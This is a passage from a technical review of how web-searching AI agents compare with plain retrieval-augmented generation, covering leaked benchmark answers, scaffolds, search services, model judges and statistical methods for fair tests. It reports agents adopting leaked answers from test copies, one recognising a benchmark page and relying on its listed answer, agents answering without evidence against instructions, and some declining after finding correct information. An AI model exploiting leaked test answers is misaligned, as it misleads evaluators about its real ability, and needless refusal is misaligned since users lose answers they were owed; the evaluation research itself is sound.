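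The main tests used the agent Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, an older set drawn from Indian entrance exams, the agent found a leaked answer for 24% of questions. On the other five sets, the share was 1% to 8%. The agent usually adopted a leaked answer quickly. On MedMCQA, 19% of its tentative answers were right just before it found a leak, and 79% one turn later.

The effect on the overall score was smaller. Without the affected questions, the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA would be about 85% instead of 87%. The paper's highest estimate of inflation is four points, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. This estimate is probably too high. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where no search returned a suspicious link, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found a leaked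 answer for only three of the 149, so leaked answers could have added at most about two points, unless the detector missed several others.

An agent has many more chances than plain RAG to find a leaked answer. If each search has a 1% chance of returning one, 30 independent searches have a 26% chance of returning at least one. When a search result shows a test question without its answer, a search-and-visit agent or a browser agent can also open the page to look for the answer, which plain RAG cannot do.

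Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On four of the five sets they analysed, an agent that had seen the question's text on a page was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the leaked answer on any later turn. But some questions are more widely copied than others, which would produce the same pattern. Plain RAG is also vulnerable, because searching for a question's exact wording is a good way to find a page that reprints it.

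Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found leaks in everyday web tasks as well. They ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and used a language model to look for shortcuts in some of the logs. They ran 33 AssistantBench tasks with a browser and 12 model configurations. In eight cases, about 2% of these runs, agents found a reference answer in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

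In one run, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper but left it out of its reply. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the page as part of a test for AI systems, treated the listed answer as definitive, and planned a further search only to confirm it. Scoring only final answers does not distinguish this second run from honest research.

Test data can also leak through an agent's scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent from the official code of a customer-service benchmark, then threw out the results when they discovered that the agent's worked examples came from the test itself.

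### Answers the model already knows

Models can answer some BrowseComp questions without searching the web. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six recent models on BrowseComp questions without any tools, allowing four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 gave the right answer at least once on 44.5% of questions, and the weakest model did so on 20.4%. These figures are higher than single-attempt accuracy, and the models may have combined facts they knew rather than remembered leaked answers.

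An agent can use such knowledge better than plain RAG can, because it can think of a candidate and then search to check it, while plain RAG sends only the original question. In logs from BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of each model's queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning instead of in a retrieved document. Part of an agent's measured lead over plain RAG may therefore come from checking good guesses, which is useful to users but will help less with questions about something the model has never encountered.

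The same paper removed all the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the agents search what remained. On average, they answered 6.2% of questions correctly within four attempts, compared with 26.1% without tools. The paper concludes that agents depend on search to confirm what they already believe. But these scores do not separate abstentions from wrong answers, and an agent that declines to answer because it finds no support is behaving sensibly.

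To reduce the role of memory, LiveBrowseComp uses 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the test was built. No model scored above 2% without tools. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the models' ranking changed. People needed about as much effort on these questions as on BrowseComp's, so greater difficulty probably does not explain the drop. Developers whose users ask about recent events can expect lower accuracy than on BrowseComp.

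### Instructions, crashes and scaffolds

AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered the scores of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because they were not confident it was sufficient. Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% on the 33 tasks at a cost of $385, while o3 scored 38.8% for $15. Some of that gap may be due to differences in caution rather than browsing skill.

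Other models gained by ignoring the instruction. Among runs that gave an answer, a model judge flagged 67% of the failures and 45% of the successes for answering without all the necessary evidence.

Agents that tried to abstain did not always succeed. The benchmark required a blank answer, but the scaffold instructed the model to return some text and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models explained what they had failed to find, and the scoring program treated the explanation as an answer. This lowers a system's measured precision even though the system did what a user would want.

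Crashes were a larger problem. In 56% of failed AssistantBench runs, the log ended without an answer, suggesting that the browser or scaffold had crashed. These failures are poor evidence about whether clicking through pages is a good way to find information, but they still matter to buyers, who may get the same crashes in normal use.

Two scaffolds that give the model the same kind of access can still differ in accuracy and cost. Kapoor and colleagues tested two browser scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use, on the 300 live-website tasks of Online Mind2Web. The costs are for a whole run.

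| Model | SeeAct accuracy | SeeAct cost | Browser-Use accuracy | Browser-Use cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | 36.3% | $237 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | 40.0% | $1,577 |

With o3, SeeAct was ten points more accurate than Browser-Use and cost $2.21 per completed task, compared with $4.27 for Browser-Use. The margin of error on the accuracy difference is between seven and eight points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Browser-Use scored higher with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but those gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The results don't show that one scaffold is better for every model.

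The differences on GAIA were larger still. Kapoor and colleagues compared their own general-purpose agent with Hugging Face's Open Deep Research on 165 questions. Both agents can search, open pages and run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning effort scored 64.2% in the general-purpose agent and 35.8% in Open Deep Research, at a similar cost. Claude Opus 4 did better in Open Deep Research, scoring 57.6% compared with 30.3% in the general-purpose agent. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both.

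These gaps of 27 and 28 points separate two systems that both search and read pages. The untrained QwQ-32B agent led plain RAG by only six points on GAIA's text-only questions. Comparing one agent with one RAG pipeline may mostly measure how well each scaffold suits the model.

Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once, because repeated runs cost too much. Some low scores may also come from technical faults. For example, if a provider temporarily refuses requests and the scaffold does not retry, the benchmark records a wrong answer.

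### The search service

A browser agent using an ordinary search engine may not get any results. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, found that CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep out automated visitors, often blocked their agent, OpenHands-Versa, when it used Google or Bing in its browser. They added a tool that sends queries directly to a search service, which was Tavily in most experiments. The agent also supports Exa and Brave.

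The result of comparing a browser agent with a search-and-visit agent can therefore depend on which one can access the search engine. If both agents can use the same search service, the test measures more directly what the browser adds.

Search services also differ in the pages they find, which affects how often benchmark answers leak. Wang and colleagues tested three commercial research agents on the same 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none.

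The paper suggests that Step's search favours Chinese pages and that Valyu's appears to draw on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on a different test whose questions came from PubMed articles. A restricted search service therefore avoids leaks only if the test's sources are outside the collection it searches.

Finding leaks also doesn't always raise a score. Gemini Deep Research scored 97% on the MedQA questions without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could not have added much.

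Some search services return a title and a short snippet, while others return long extracts or a written summary. A good summary can save the agent a page visit, and with it one model call and perhaps 2,500 tokens of reading. But a summary can also introduce errors that the agent can't easily notice.

Suppose a summary for the lighthouse question states that the Tarnmouth museum opens at 10 a.m. on Sundays, because the service read only the summer timetable. The agent would not see the month menu or know that 10 a.m. was the summer opening time, so it would have little reason to open the page. If the service had returned only a link, the agent would have had to open the page and might have found the menu.

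Kapoor and colleagues report a case in which an agent answered from incomplete results. GPT-4.1 had to find which of three trading cards had fallen most in price. It took one card's highest price from a search snippet without visiting the page, and found no highest price for another. It still chose a card, though it didn't have enough information to compare the three.

### A changing web and a frozen one

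Even with the same search service, a test on the live web changes after it is written. Pages move, disappear or begin to block automated visitors, and search engines change their rankings. The correct answers can also change. If the museum began opening at 10 a.m. in March, an agent that read the current timetable correctly would be marked wrong, while one that relied on an old page would be marked right. Leaks tend to raise scores over time and missing pages tend to lower them, so a change in score is hard to interpret.

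*LiveBrowseComp* limits this problem by dropping questions whose answers might change within its 90-day window, such as a film's total earnings, and by keeping archived copies of the benchmark. The model being tested may also change. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name developers use to call it. Runs from before and after the switch therefore test different models under the same name.

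Freezing the pages removes much of this uncertainty. The company FutureSearch (2025) built Deep Research Bench around RetroSearch, which gives agents saved pages instead of live ones. It stores thousands of pages for each task, often tens of thousands. Agents can still choose their own searches and documents, but later agents can search the same material.

FutureSearch ran 12 models in a simple ReAct agent on the saved pages. It also ran 11 commercial research tools once each, but these had to use the live web. Some tasks asked the agent to recreate a result that a person had already published, with that person's website blocked. FutureSearch could not block sites for the commercial tools, so it tested them on a smaller set of 66 tasks.

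ChatGPT with o3 and web search had the highest score, clearly above o3 in FutureSearch's own ReAct agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the ReAct agent than in Anthropic's products, which may be partly because those products apparently could not read PDF files at the time. The two models scored about the same in the ReAct agent, so whether a commercial tool beat it depended on the product.

Tools designed for longer research did not always do better than ordinary web search. ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search beat OpenAI Deep Research, although Gemini Deep Research beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search.

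These comparisons also mix saved and live pages, so some of the difference may come from the pages each system searched. Qian and Liu avoided this problem by running one agent on both, but its better results on saved pages are hard to interpret because those pages came from its own earlier runs on the test questions.

A frozen collection can also be too small to imitate web search. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, argue that the 100,000 documents in BrowseComp-Plus make it too easy to pick out the right page. They adapted 232 BrowseComp questions to a Wikipedia index of 25.6 million documents. In their method, a language model writes a single BM25 query, choosing and weighting its terms. The top 100 results included only 36% of the relevant documents, but the method still did better than agents that could search for up to 100 turns.

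This result concerns finding documents, not answering questions. It still suggests that one well-written query can compete with repeated searching in a large collection, an advantage that plain RAG does not get.

### How often model judges are wrong

Many of the accuracy scores in these studies depend on a model judge. The measured error rate for short answers is low: McCleary and Ghawaly checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts by hand and found five errors (0.8%), two on HotpotQA and three on 2WikiMultihopQA. In all five, the judge had rejected a correct answer. They checked only 200 verdicts per question set, so the true error rate on 2WikiMultihopQA could still be about 4%.

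Errors at this rate would hardly change a gap of ten points if they affected every system equally, but they might affect some systems more than others. Plain RAG may return only a name, while an agent may write a paragraph that mentions several candidates before choosing one, which could be harder to mark. The hand check covered search-only agents on Wikipedia questions, so it does not show how fairly a judge compares different kinds of system.

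Judges seem to make more errors when they read pages or logs. Wang and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to decide whether a page revealed an answer. On one medical set, it found 83% of the leaks people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed 95% of the leaks it flagged.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked samples of their judge's flags by hand. Reviewers agreed with 87% of the flags for unsupported answers on AssistantBench, and with 94% and 100% of the flags for two other behaviours on other benchmarks. The figures for leaks and unsupported answers are therefore less certain than scores based on short answers.

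## How to run a fair comparison

A tester can control most of the problems the audits found, such as leaked answers, crashes and mismatched scaffolds, by making several decisions in order before running any system.

### State the claim

A test can compare whole systems by how many questions they answer correctly on a given budget, or it can measure what one component adds. A test of whole systems may change the model, prompts and tools at once, because a buyer gets them together, but a test of one component should change only that component.

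*Dissecting Agentic RAG* (Shaikh, 2026) shows how easily the two claims get mixed up. On 5,000 HotpotQA questions, a small model gave exactly the reference answer 43.1% of the time with one dense search. It scored 53.2% with a full pipeline, which split each question into sub-questions, searched for each and re-ranked the results. Shaikh notes that the two systems differ in several ways, but credits most of the gain to repeated searching, because limiting the pipeline to one step lowered its score to 46.1%.

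That one-step version searched only for the first sub-question, which is a severe handicap. Another version, which ran a single search on the original question and kept the re-ranker, scored 51.9%. Splitting the question and searching again therefore added little more than one point, and most of the ten-point gain probably came from better retrieval.

### Choose the questions

The search agent's advantage should grow with the number of hops, and the browser agent's should appear only on questions that require interacting with a page. So before testing any system, the tester should label each question with its number of hops and whether it needs a browser. One person finds the answer and records the route, including every fact that a later step depends on. A second person then looks for the answer using only searches and pages converted to text. If that person finds it, the question doesn't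 need a browser, even if the recorded route used one.

The mix of questions can determine the result. Suppose an agent leads plain RAG by 5 points on single-hop questions and by 30 on chained ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show a lead of 17.5 points, but users who ask nine single-hop questions for every chained one would see a lead of 7.5. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed queries from a currency-trading platform and standard benchmarks and found that simple retrieval could answer about 60% of them. Other users will have a different mix, so it makes sense to report results for each question type separately and let readers apply their own weights.

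The set should also contain some questions with no answer, to test whether systems abstain. The tester needs about 50 more questions for tuning, which don't count towards the score. Newly written questions reduce the risk of leaks.

### Choose the systems to compare

A full comparison tests seven versions of the system, called arms. Each arm in the table differs from the one above it mainly in one respect.

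| Arm | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Closed-book model | |
| Plain RAG with a strong retriever and a re-ranker | The value of one good search |
| Iterative RAG | The value of searching again under a fixed program |
| Search-only agent | The value of letting the model choose its queries and when to stop |
| Search-and-visit agent | The value of opening pages |
| Browser agent that also has the search and visit tools | The value of clicking, typing and seeing the page |
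| The same browser agent without those tools | The cost of searching and reading through the browser alone |

The comparisons are fair only if the other settings match. Iterative RAG and the search-only agent need the same number of results per search and the same maximum number of rounds. The browser agent in the sixth row has to keep both text tools, or the comparison will mix the benefit of clicking with the loss of a quick way to read. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* followed this principle by giving its agent only a retrieval tool, so that planning tools or outside services could not affect its results.

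Few tests need all seven arms. For example, two arms that differ only in whether the model can open pages are enough to measure what opening pages adds. The closed-book arm is always worth including because it takes little compute and measures how many questions the model can answer from memory.

Plain RAG needs the most care, since a weak version makes every agent look good. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), the top-ranked result from a single search was relevant 8.4% of the time on average, compared with 43.5% for an agent with search and reading tools using GPT-5-mini and 49.6% using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gap may come from the search service behind both, which sacrificed some retrieval quality for speed and scale, since only the agent could search again. A plain RAG baseline should therefore use combined search with a re-ranker, which raised the accuracy of six agents by an average of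 9.3 points over BM25 in McCleary and Ghawaly's tests on HotpotQA.

### Keep everything else the same

Every arm should use the same model version, reasoning setting and search provider. On the live web, the tester should also run all the arms on a question within an hour or so of each other, because arms run a week apart would be tested on different versions of the web.

Short answers are the easiest to mark consistently. When *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* asked people which of two longer answers was better, two people agreed on 72% of the pairs, and people agreed with the model judge on 65%. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty in BrowseComp-Plus by requiring a fixed format with an exact answer, a confidence from 0% to 100% and an explanation that cites documents. The judge then only has to compare the exact answer with the reference.

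The abstention rule should be worded the same way in every arm, and nothing else in the scaffold should contradict it. Even then, the rule can affect the arms differently. Ning and colleagues told both their single-search RAG system and their agents to answer only when confident. With just one retrieved passage, cautious models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro often declined to answer, which made their accuracy look higher than it was. Reporting the answer rate and precision alongside overall accuracy prevents this confusion.

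A fair comparison can use different settings for each system. *Agentic-R* (2026) found that retrievers trained for single-search RAG did not consistently beat general-purpose ones when an agent used them, possibly because agents write different queries from people. A retriever chosen to suit one system may therefore put another at a disadvantage. It is fairer to tune each system on the same questions, try the same number of configurations for each, and then freeze the best one. The tester should publish the configurations tried for each system so that readers can check that the tuning effort was equal.

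For every attempt, the log should contain:

- the question, the model version, the time and the settings
- every query, result, page address and action, with a saved copy of each page or screenshot
- input, cached and output tokens, search fees and waiting time
- the reason the run stopped, the answer and the judge's verdict

McCleary and Ghawaly also computed a hash (a digital fingerprint) of their question set to confirm that every model received the same questions. They logged tokens and searches for each question, so a reader can recalculate the cost at other prices. Waiting time needs to be measured in a separate run with little else going on, because heavy parallel use can distort it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the times from their large parallel runs may include delays from providers' rate limits.

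The tester should decide in advance how to handle crashes. One reasonable rule is to retry once, count a second crash as a failure and report the number of crashes. Each arm should also run at least three times. Shaikh ran each system once, and says the resulting intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. With three runs, each question gets a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the analysis compares those scores. Treating 200 questions run three times as 600 separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

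### Equal budgets or each system at its best

Testers disagree about whether the systems should have equal budgets. Those in favor argue that an agent that spends thirty times as much as plain RAG should do better, so the result may show only that spending more helps. Equal budgets also match the choice a buyer faces, because the same money could pay for either an agent or a stronger model that reads the results of one search.

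The argument against giving every system the same budget is that they can't all use it well, so the comparison ends up testing configurations nobody would deploy. Plain RAG with thirty times its usual budget can read many more passages or take a vote over repeated answers, but it still can't run a second search. An agent limited to plain RAG's budget may have to stop before its first search returns anything useful.

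Letting each system run at its best avoids those artificial limits, but the results then depend on who does the tuning. McCleary and Ghawaly used one untuned prompt for every model, so they say the differences between their models reflect how each responds to a shared scaffold and may not show its best performance. Their approach makes sense for measuring the effect of a search limit but is a poor way to choose a product.

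With an accuracy-cost curve, the tester largely avoids having to choose a single budget for the comparison. The tester runs each system at several settings, such as limiting an agent to 3, 10 and 30 searches, and plots accuracy against average cost. Readers can then compare the systems at any budget. The useful points lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other system is both more accurate and cheaper.

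Kapoor and colleagues plotted such frontiers for nine benchmarks. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. The plots join the points with straight lines because a buyer can split questions randomly between two systems. If one system costs $0.01 per question and another $0.30, sending half the questions to each costs $0.155 per question on average and gives an accuracy halfway between the two. A third system at that price is worth using only if it is more accurate than the mixture.

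Counting tokens instead of dollars can change which systems are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens in three of eight benchmarks but for dollars in only one. Prices also change quickly (OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release), so it is best to report both units. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) plots accuracy against retrieval time instead. Plain RAG with BM25 took 0.10 seconds and was on the frontier, while pipelines built by coding agents took between 0.50 and 2.01 seconds. For five of those pipelines, some other system was both faster and more accurate.

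*Raven* (2026) is a good example of how to combine a controlled test with a product comparison. It runs three research scaffolds on the same three models with the same search and page tools, and reports the gain on matched questions. It lists commercial services separately as reference points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Raven's own scaffold had the highest accuracy of the three and cost $0.024 per question, while Gemini Deep Research scored 63.2% at about $1.67 per question. The paper bases its main claim on the shared-model results because the commercial costs follow each provider's own accounting.

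### An example with 200 questions

In this invented test, plain RAG answers 84 of 200 questions correctly (42%) and a search-and-visit agent answers 120 (60%). Both systems answer the same questions, so the tester can sort the results into four groups.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG right | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| RAG wrong | 50 | 66 | 116 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The gap is 36 questions, or 18 points. All of it comes from the 64 questions on which the systems differ. With b = 50 questions that only the agent got right, c = 14 that only RAG got right and n = 200, the 95% margin of error is

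1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.074

The gap is therefore 18 points, with a margin of about 7.4 points either side, or roughly 11 to 25 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the margin to 9.6 points. McNemar's exact test, which Shaikh uses, gives the probability that 64 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 14. That probability is less than 1 in 100,000, so chance is a very poor explanation for the agent's lead.

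Detecting smaller differences takes more questions. If the systems still disagreed on 32% of questions, the interval around a five-point lead would exclude zero only with about 490 questions or more. A group of 50 questions, such as those that need page interaction, would have a margin of about 15 points at the rates in the table. With several runs per question, or with groups of different sizes, a bootstrap is easier than a formula. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

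Suppose RAG costs $0.01 per attempt and the agent $0.30. The cost per correct answer is then $0.024 for RAG and $0.50 for the agent. Dividing the $0.29 difference in cost by the 0.18 gap in accuracy gives $1.61 for each extra correct answer. The accuracy gap is uncertain, and at the ends of its interval this cost would be $1.14 or $2.74. The test therefore supports using the agent if a correct answer is worth $5, but not if it is worth $1. At $2, the agent is probably worth buying, but a larger test could reverse that.

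The 14 questions that only RAG got right are worth reading one by one. An agent may have found a good answer and then rejected it, or a page may have been down that day.

### Trying RAG first

A system could run RAG on every question and pass only the doubtful answers to the agent. Let d be the share of RAG's wrong answers that its check catches, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the agent does equally well on flagged and unflagged questions within each row of the table of results, the combined system has

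accuracy = 0.42 + 0.25d − 0.07f

cost = $0.01 + $0.30 × (0.58d + 0.42f)

The 0.25 comes from the 50 questions that only the agent got right, and the 0.07 from the 14 that only RAG got right. The bracketed term in the second formula is the share of questions sent to the agent. The formulas include no cost for the check.

| System | Wrong answers caught (d) | Right answers flagged (f) | Accuracy | Cost per question | Extra cost per extra correct answer, compared with RAG |
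|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | | | 42% | $0.01 | |
| RAG, then agent on a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 51% | $0.16 | $1.67 |
| RAG, then agent after a weak check | 50% | 20% | 53% | $0.12 | $1.01 |
| RAG, then agent after a good check | 80% | 20% | 61% | $0.17 | $0.88 |
| RAG, then agent after a perfect check | 100% | 0% | 67% | $0.18 | $0.70 |
| Agent on every question | | | 60% | $0.30 | $1.61 |

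With a good check, the combined system matches the agent's accuracy at a little over half the cost. With a perfect check, it scores seven points higher than the agent because it keeps RAG's 14 correct answers to questions the agent would have got wrong. Replacing the check with a coin toss is no more accurate than randomly splitting questions between the two systems, and it costs slightly more because RAG runs on every question. A check that catches only 3% of wrong answers raises accuracy by less than one point. A "no definite answer" rule would have caught about that share of OpenAI Deep Research's wrong answers on BearCubs.

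The best threshold for passing a question to the agent depends on how much a correct answer is worth. If a correct answer is worth $2, using the agent is worth the cost when the chance that RAG is wrong exceeds about 53%. At $5, the threshold falls to about 38%.

A check can use several signals. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) describes a system where a model judges the first RAG answer, returns it if it seems adequate, and otherwise splits the question and searches again. *HALT* (2026) trains a small verifier to test whether the retrieved text supports every hop, and stops the agent when it has enough evidence. The same test could be used to decide when to start an agent. On the lighthouse question, the verifier would find support for the designer but not for the birthplace or the opening time, so the question would go to the agent even if the RAG answer sounded confident.

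Confidence alone gives mixed results. In a small study, *AB-RAG*, Kamthan (2026) found that high-confidence answers to factual questions were exactly right 57.6% of the time and low-confidence ones never were. In the formulas, f was zero, but many wrong answers still passed the check. Only the model's certainty predicted correctness well. Agreement between the answer and the evidence was a poor signal for short answers.

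Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods for deciding when a small model should search. On TriviaQA, one simple measure of uncertainty triggered a search for 22% of questions and scored 65.0%, compared with 61.0% for searching every time. On HotpotQA, the same measure triggered a search for 99% of questions, so it saved almost no searches. Some checks require far more computation than the searches they control. One such check made 80 model calls per question on MuSiQue and scored 10.2%, while a single search with one model call scored 10.0%.

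A router can also choose a method from the question alone. Adaptive-RAG, an early example, chooses between no search, one search and iterative RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that no search takes 0.35 seconds per question, one search 3.08 seconds and iterative RAG 27.18 seconds. Adaptive-RAG sends 9% of questions to no search, 53% to one search and 38% to iterative RAG, for an average of about 12 seconds. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests on 2WikiMultihopQA, it matched the accuracy of iterative RAG (45.4%) with 40% fewer searches, but it used more model calls (5.2 against 4.4), so a router that saves searches may still raise the bill.

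*RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest routing test here, with 7,727 questions over four collections. With DeepSeek-V3, the best router chose a method that answered correctly 43.7% of the time. The "best fixed" choice scored 39.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 60.8%. However, the "best fixed" choice was plain RAG, which was the method most often labelled best but not the most accurate one. A hybrid of text and graph retrieval beat the best router on three of the four collections, and would have averaged about 45% with the collections weighted as in the router's score.

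Routing did save tokens in that test. On MuSiQue, a router scored 35.0% with 7,500 tokens per question, while the hybrid scored 38.6% with 22,000. On legal documents, the router used about a quarter of the hybrid's tokens and scored three points lower. *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (2026) routed the same benchmark's questions by their wording alone and saved 28.1% of tokens in a simulation. Shaikh's router, which followed hand-written rules, scored 1.8 points below a version that always used combined search, because nearly every question contained a name and the rules sent most questions with names to BM25.

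Better routing can also raise accuracy at the same cost. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), a learned router and a simpler one each sent about a third of 1,800 questions to a method costing five times as much. The learned router scored 0.324 on a 0-to-1 measure of answer overlap, and the simpler one scored 0.295.

A2RAG, the closest match to the invented example, starts with retrieval that needs little compute and moves to more demanding methods when the evidence seems insufficient. On 200 HotpotQA questions, 58% ended at the first stage, 25% at the second and 13% at the third, while 4% failed. On the multi-hop questions, it used an average of 16,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for iterative RAG. Its accuracy was 32.2%, slightly below the 33.9% of the best single-method system, but the difference is well within sampling error.

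These measurements all come from fixed collections, and their more expensive option is a longer retrieval pipeline rather than a web agent. A developer who wants to put RAG in front of an agent should therefore measure d and f on the tuning questions, which requires only RAG's answers, the reference answers and the check's output.

### A checklist for reading a published comparison

- Does the headline concern whole systems or one component, and did the test change only what the headline names?
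- How many searches did the "RAG" system run, what chose the queries, and did it have a re-ranker?
- Did every system use the same model version and search provider, over the same dates?
- Did the testers run the baselines themselves or copy the scores from earlier papers?
- Who tuned each system, for how long, and on which questions?
- How many questions need more than one hop, and how many need a page to be operated?
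- Did the testers remove questions that one of the systems could already answer?
- Did every system follow the same rule on abstaining, and does the paper give answer rates?
- On how many questions was only one system right? If the paper gives just two percentages, the unpaired margin is usually a cautious substitute.
- How many times did each system run, and how did the testers count crashes?
- Does the cost include search fees, re-rankers, page summarisers and failed attempts, and does the paper give tokens as well as dollars?
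- Would a random mixture of a cheaper system and a dearer one do as well for the same money?
- Did anyone read a sample of the logs for leaked answers and check the judge's verdicts by hand?
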